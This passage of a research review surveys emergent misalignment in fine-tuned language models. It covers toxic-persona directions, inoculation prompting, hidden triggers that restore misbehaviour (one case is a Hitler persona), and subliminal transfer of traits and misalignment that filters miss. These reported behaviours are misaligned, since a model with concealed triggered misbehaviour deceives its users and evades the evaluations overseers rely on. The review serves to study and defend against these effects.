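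The graphs suggest that alignment is fairly robust, since effects outside coding are noticeable only when more than 75% of the data is wrong. For health, this conflicts with the OpenAI result. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can make a model look perfectly safe even if one in twenty of its sampled answers would be malicious.

### Personas

To see what the bad data had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates the model's internal activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

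$$a \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant. The dictionary has 2.1 million directions, but at most 64 of the strengths $z_i$ are above zero for any one token. The team kept the 1,000 directions whose strengths rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then added each direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour, much as Yang and colleagues did with their persona vector for flattery.

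Ten directions had a strong effect. The strongest activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others activate on sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by making the model more like a character who would give such advice, and the model picks up that character's other habits too.

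A toy calculation shows why this could produce a threshold. Suppose a model is unsure which of two characters it should play: a helpful one who answers wrongly 1% of the time, or a malicious one who does so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each wrong demonstration multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, and each correct one multiplies them by $0.5/0.99$, or about a half. If a share $f$ of the data is wrong, the malicious character gains ground when

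$$f\ln 50 + (1-f)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} > 0$$

which means when $f$ is above about 15%. If the helpful character were wrong 10% of the time, the threshold would be about 27%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, so the numbers mean little, but the comparison is useful. Honest programmers write insecure code fairly often, whereas few honest advisers would tell someone never to see a doctor. The code is therefore weaker evidence of malice, which would fit its higher threshold. The OpenAI team has a duller explanation for why code had a weaker effect overall, namely that they generated the code data in a different way.

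The toxic persona direction also became more active in both code and health when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. This might give developers an early warning. But the team already knew about this misbehaviour, and an unknown kind would be harder to find.

### Accidental errors and easy repairs

Most wrong answers in a mixed chat dataset are honest mistakes, whereas the OpenAI team asked GPT-4o to write wrong answers. An experiment in the paper's appendix is closer to training on ShareGPT or OpenAssistant. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on real errors by people, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code and about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions, and compared the results with those from good human-written data.

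The effect was much weaker. Some models produced misaligned answers, but they were also becoming incoherent, often after only five to ten training steps. For every dataset, checkpoints that were still coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Models trained on bad human data did only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on good human data, and the toxic persona direction was not very active. Both misalignment and incoherence decreased when GPT-4o lightly reworded the examples, so the cause may have been unfamiliar writing more than wrong content. In the toy calculation, ordinary mistakes barely distinguish a malicious character from a helpful one. The team doesn't rule out that more plainly malicious human data could cause emergent misalignment.

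Data that would pass a check for factual errors can also cause broad misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some broad misalignment.

The broad misalignment appears easy to reverse. The OpenAI team took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, but 35 steps of four would be 140.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

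### Open models and early stopping

GPT-4o may be unusually susceptible to broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure or insecure code. The models then completed 240 sentences such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The gap in the table is the secure model's score minus the insecure model's, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap. The last column gives the share of the coding task that the model had learned by the latest checkpoint at which the gap was not significant.

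| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Task learned before misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* | 97% and 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* | 100% |

Only the first two models were misaligned with both seeds. The other seven open models, not in the table, never showed the effect, although one has results for only one seed. The count of two in twelve is somewhat fragile. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger gap with its first seed than Qwen3-235B did, but the result was too noisy to count. In one run, a Llama model trained on insecure code was significantly better aligned than its counterpart trained on secure code.

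Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the gap correlated with model size (correlation coefficient 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a few very large models may be responsible for this, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. OpenChat, with 13 billion parameters, is in the size range where insecure code had little reliable effect.

Their main recommendation is to stop training early. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before the gap became significant. This is encouraging, but a smaller gap may have existed earlier. And because the task was to write insecure code, a developer who had collected such code by accident could stop early, avoid the broad misalignment, and still release a model that writes insecure code.

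Early stopping was less successful with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. This may be partly because several sentences in the test are about harm and human safety, which is close to what the models had learned to be reckless about. Seven of the 12 models also became less accurate on TruthfulQA. Early stopping avoided that loss in four of the six cases analysed, with at least 90% of the task still learned.

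OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide the checkpoints needed for early stopping, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Another possible remedy is to keep the bad answers but change the prompts to request them, as in the training data for Betley and colleagues' comparison model, where users asked for vulnerable code. Tan and colleagues turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. During training, they add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use.

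In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. In a second experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had the prompt. The trained model reliably answered in French. This setup resembles labelling the poor part of a mixed dataset and leaving the rest unlabelled.

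For insecure code, the team used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which almost eliminated the broad misalignment. But the inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent, possibly because the prompt described general malice and not the coding flaw.

The team's explanation is that the prompt makes the bad answer less surprising. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, SFT's push on that word falls from 0.99 to 0.05, leaving little to change the model's general habits. In the toy calculation, a helpful character asked for a wrong answer is as likely to give one as a malicious character is, so the demonstration is no longer evidence for one character over the other.

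The prompt's wording matters. A prompt about writing code that didn't mention the flaw did not prevent misalignment, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

### Misbehaviour that returns with its context

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave only when something like the training prompt is present. Tan and colleagues found that they could bring the misalignment back with other system prompts, even "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues tested this more widely and found that two other common remedies, diluting the bad data with good data and training on good data afterwards, have the same weakness.

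They asked Betley and colleagues' eight questions both with and without a cue from the training data. For insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution to 20% insecure code, the rest good chat data | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
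| Dilution to 20% insecure code, the rest good chat data | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good chat examples after the insecure code | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |
| Users ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

The dilution results are the most troubling for anyone with a mixed dataset. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o appeared almost perfectly aligned on the ordinary questions, so a little good chat data was enough to hide the problem from the standard test. With the cue, misalignment was still detectable when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. The OpenAI team's thresholds of 25% and 75% therefore indicate when the effects of bad data will show up in ordinary conversation, but the harm can start at lower proportions.

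Good data at the end of training worked much better. The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, which is weak evidence of lasting damage. The teaching result also varied by model. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with a similar cue.

A non-technical cue can also trigger misaligned answers. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for someone bored on a road trip.

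Inoculation can leave a model with unexpected triggers. One dataset included 90 harmless-looking personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, and after ordinary training GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. The researchers then trained it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when given the training prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also trigger the behavior. Results varied by seed, from 0% to 90% for the request to be funny, and a different inoculation prompt had far fewer accidental triggers.

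The hidden behaviour was less common when a model trained on false answers it had written itself, and when the training data included reasoning. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. With the prompt restored, 21.6% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's answers, and its rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included that model's reasoning. The team thinks the reasoning helps by explaining why a wrong answer is appropriate. But the rate was only 6.3% when the other model reasoned before answering and the team deleted its reasoning from the data, so most of the improvement must have another source.

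These results may help explain why inoculation has worked well at Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning. The models in that work learned from their own answers and reasoned throughout. However, the tests were run without the training prompt, so they would have missed behaviour that depends on it.

### Quality labels as triggers

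OpenChat's source tags and a judge's quality labels also link a kind of answer to text in the prompt, so they could in the same way confine bad behaviour to prompts with a particular label and preserve it there. None of the experiments above used a chat dataset with such labels, but one of Tan and colleagues' experiments was similar. They trained a model on 6,000 insecure coding examples marked with a meaningless string and 6,000 secure examples without it. The model was misaligned only when the string was present.

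The same kind of string had failed as an inoculation prompt when every training example was insecure. The secure examples probably made the difference by showing the model how to behave without the label. OpenChat's two tags provide the same contrast, so they might keep ordinary users from seeing GPT-3.5's faults, though anyone who downloads the model can use the GPT-3.5 tag.

Accidental triggers may be a greater risk for labels made of ordinary words. If "Never adopt any unexpected characters" can trigger an unexpected character, a user who asks a model not to give a low-quality answer might conceivably trigger the behaviour it learned under the label "low". None of these studies tested this. Labelling also keeps a fault out of the model's normal behaviour only if the fault is labelled. OpenChat gives GPT-4's errors its better tag, and an answer with a subtle error that a judge model misses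 goes into training as a good answer.

Several papers from 2026 try replacing the English label with a special token. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which concerns dangerous biological knowledge, puts a marker token just before each hazardous answer. It also includes the same questions without the marker, followed by a refusal. Users never see the marker, and training never teaches the model to produce it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a label that users cannot type, and claims better results than other forms of inoculation.

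Keeping the token secret may not prevent other prompts from triggering misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models to associate bad behaviour with a made-up "quarantine" token. After fine-tuning on risky advice, system prompts that resembled the training prompts but left out the token still raised misalignment. Replacing the token with English synonyms that the models had suggested often raised it too. The effect varied widely between seeds. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further repair, which is to train an inoculated model on its own well-behaved answers with the inoculation prompt put back. This targets the trigger directly, but the developer has to know what the trigger is.

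### Traits that a filter can't see

Discarding bad answers avoids the problem of triggers if the filter can recognise those answers. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that it sometimes can't. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers became fonder of owls, even though the lists never mentioned them. The team called this effect subliminal learning. Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after the team had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

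The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different base models. It is therefore unlikely to affect someone who fine-tunes LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, but it is a more serious problem for a developer whose models write training data for their successors. That developer would need to check both the data and the model that wrote it. Tan and colleagues found early signs that an inoculation prompt can also reduce this kind of transfer.
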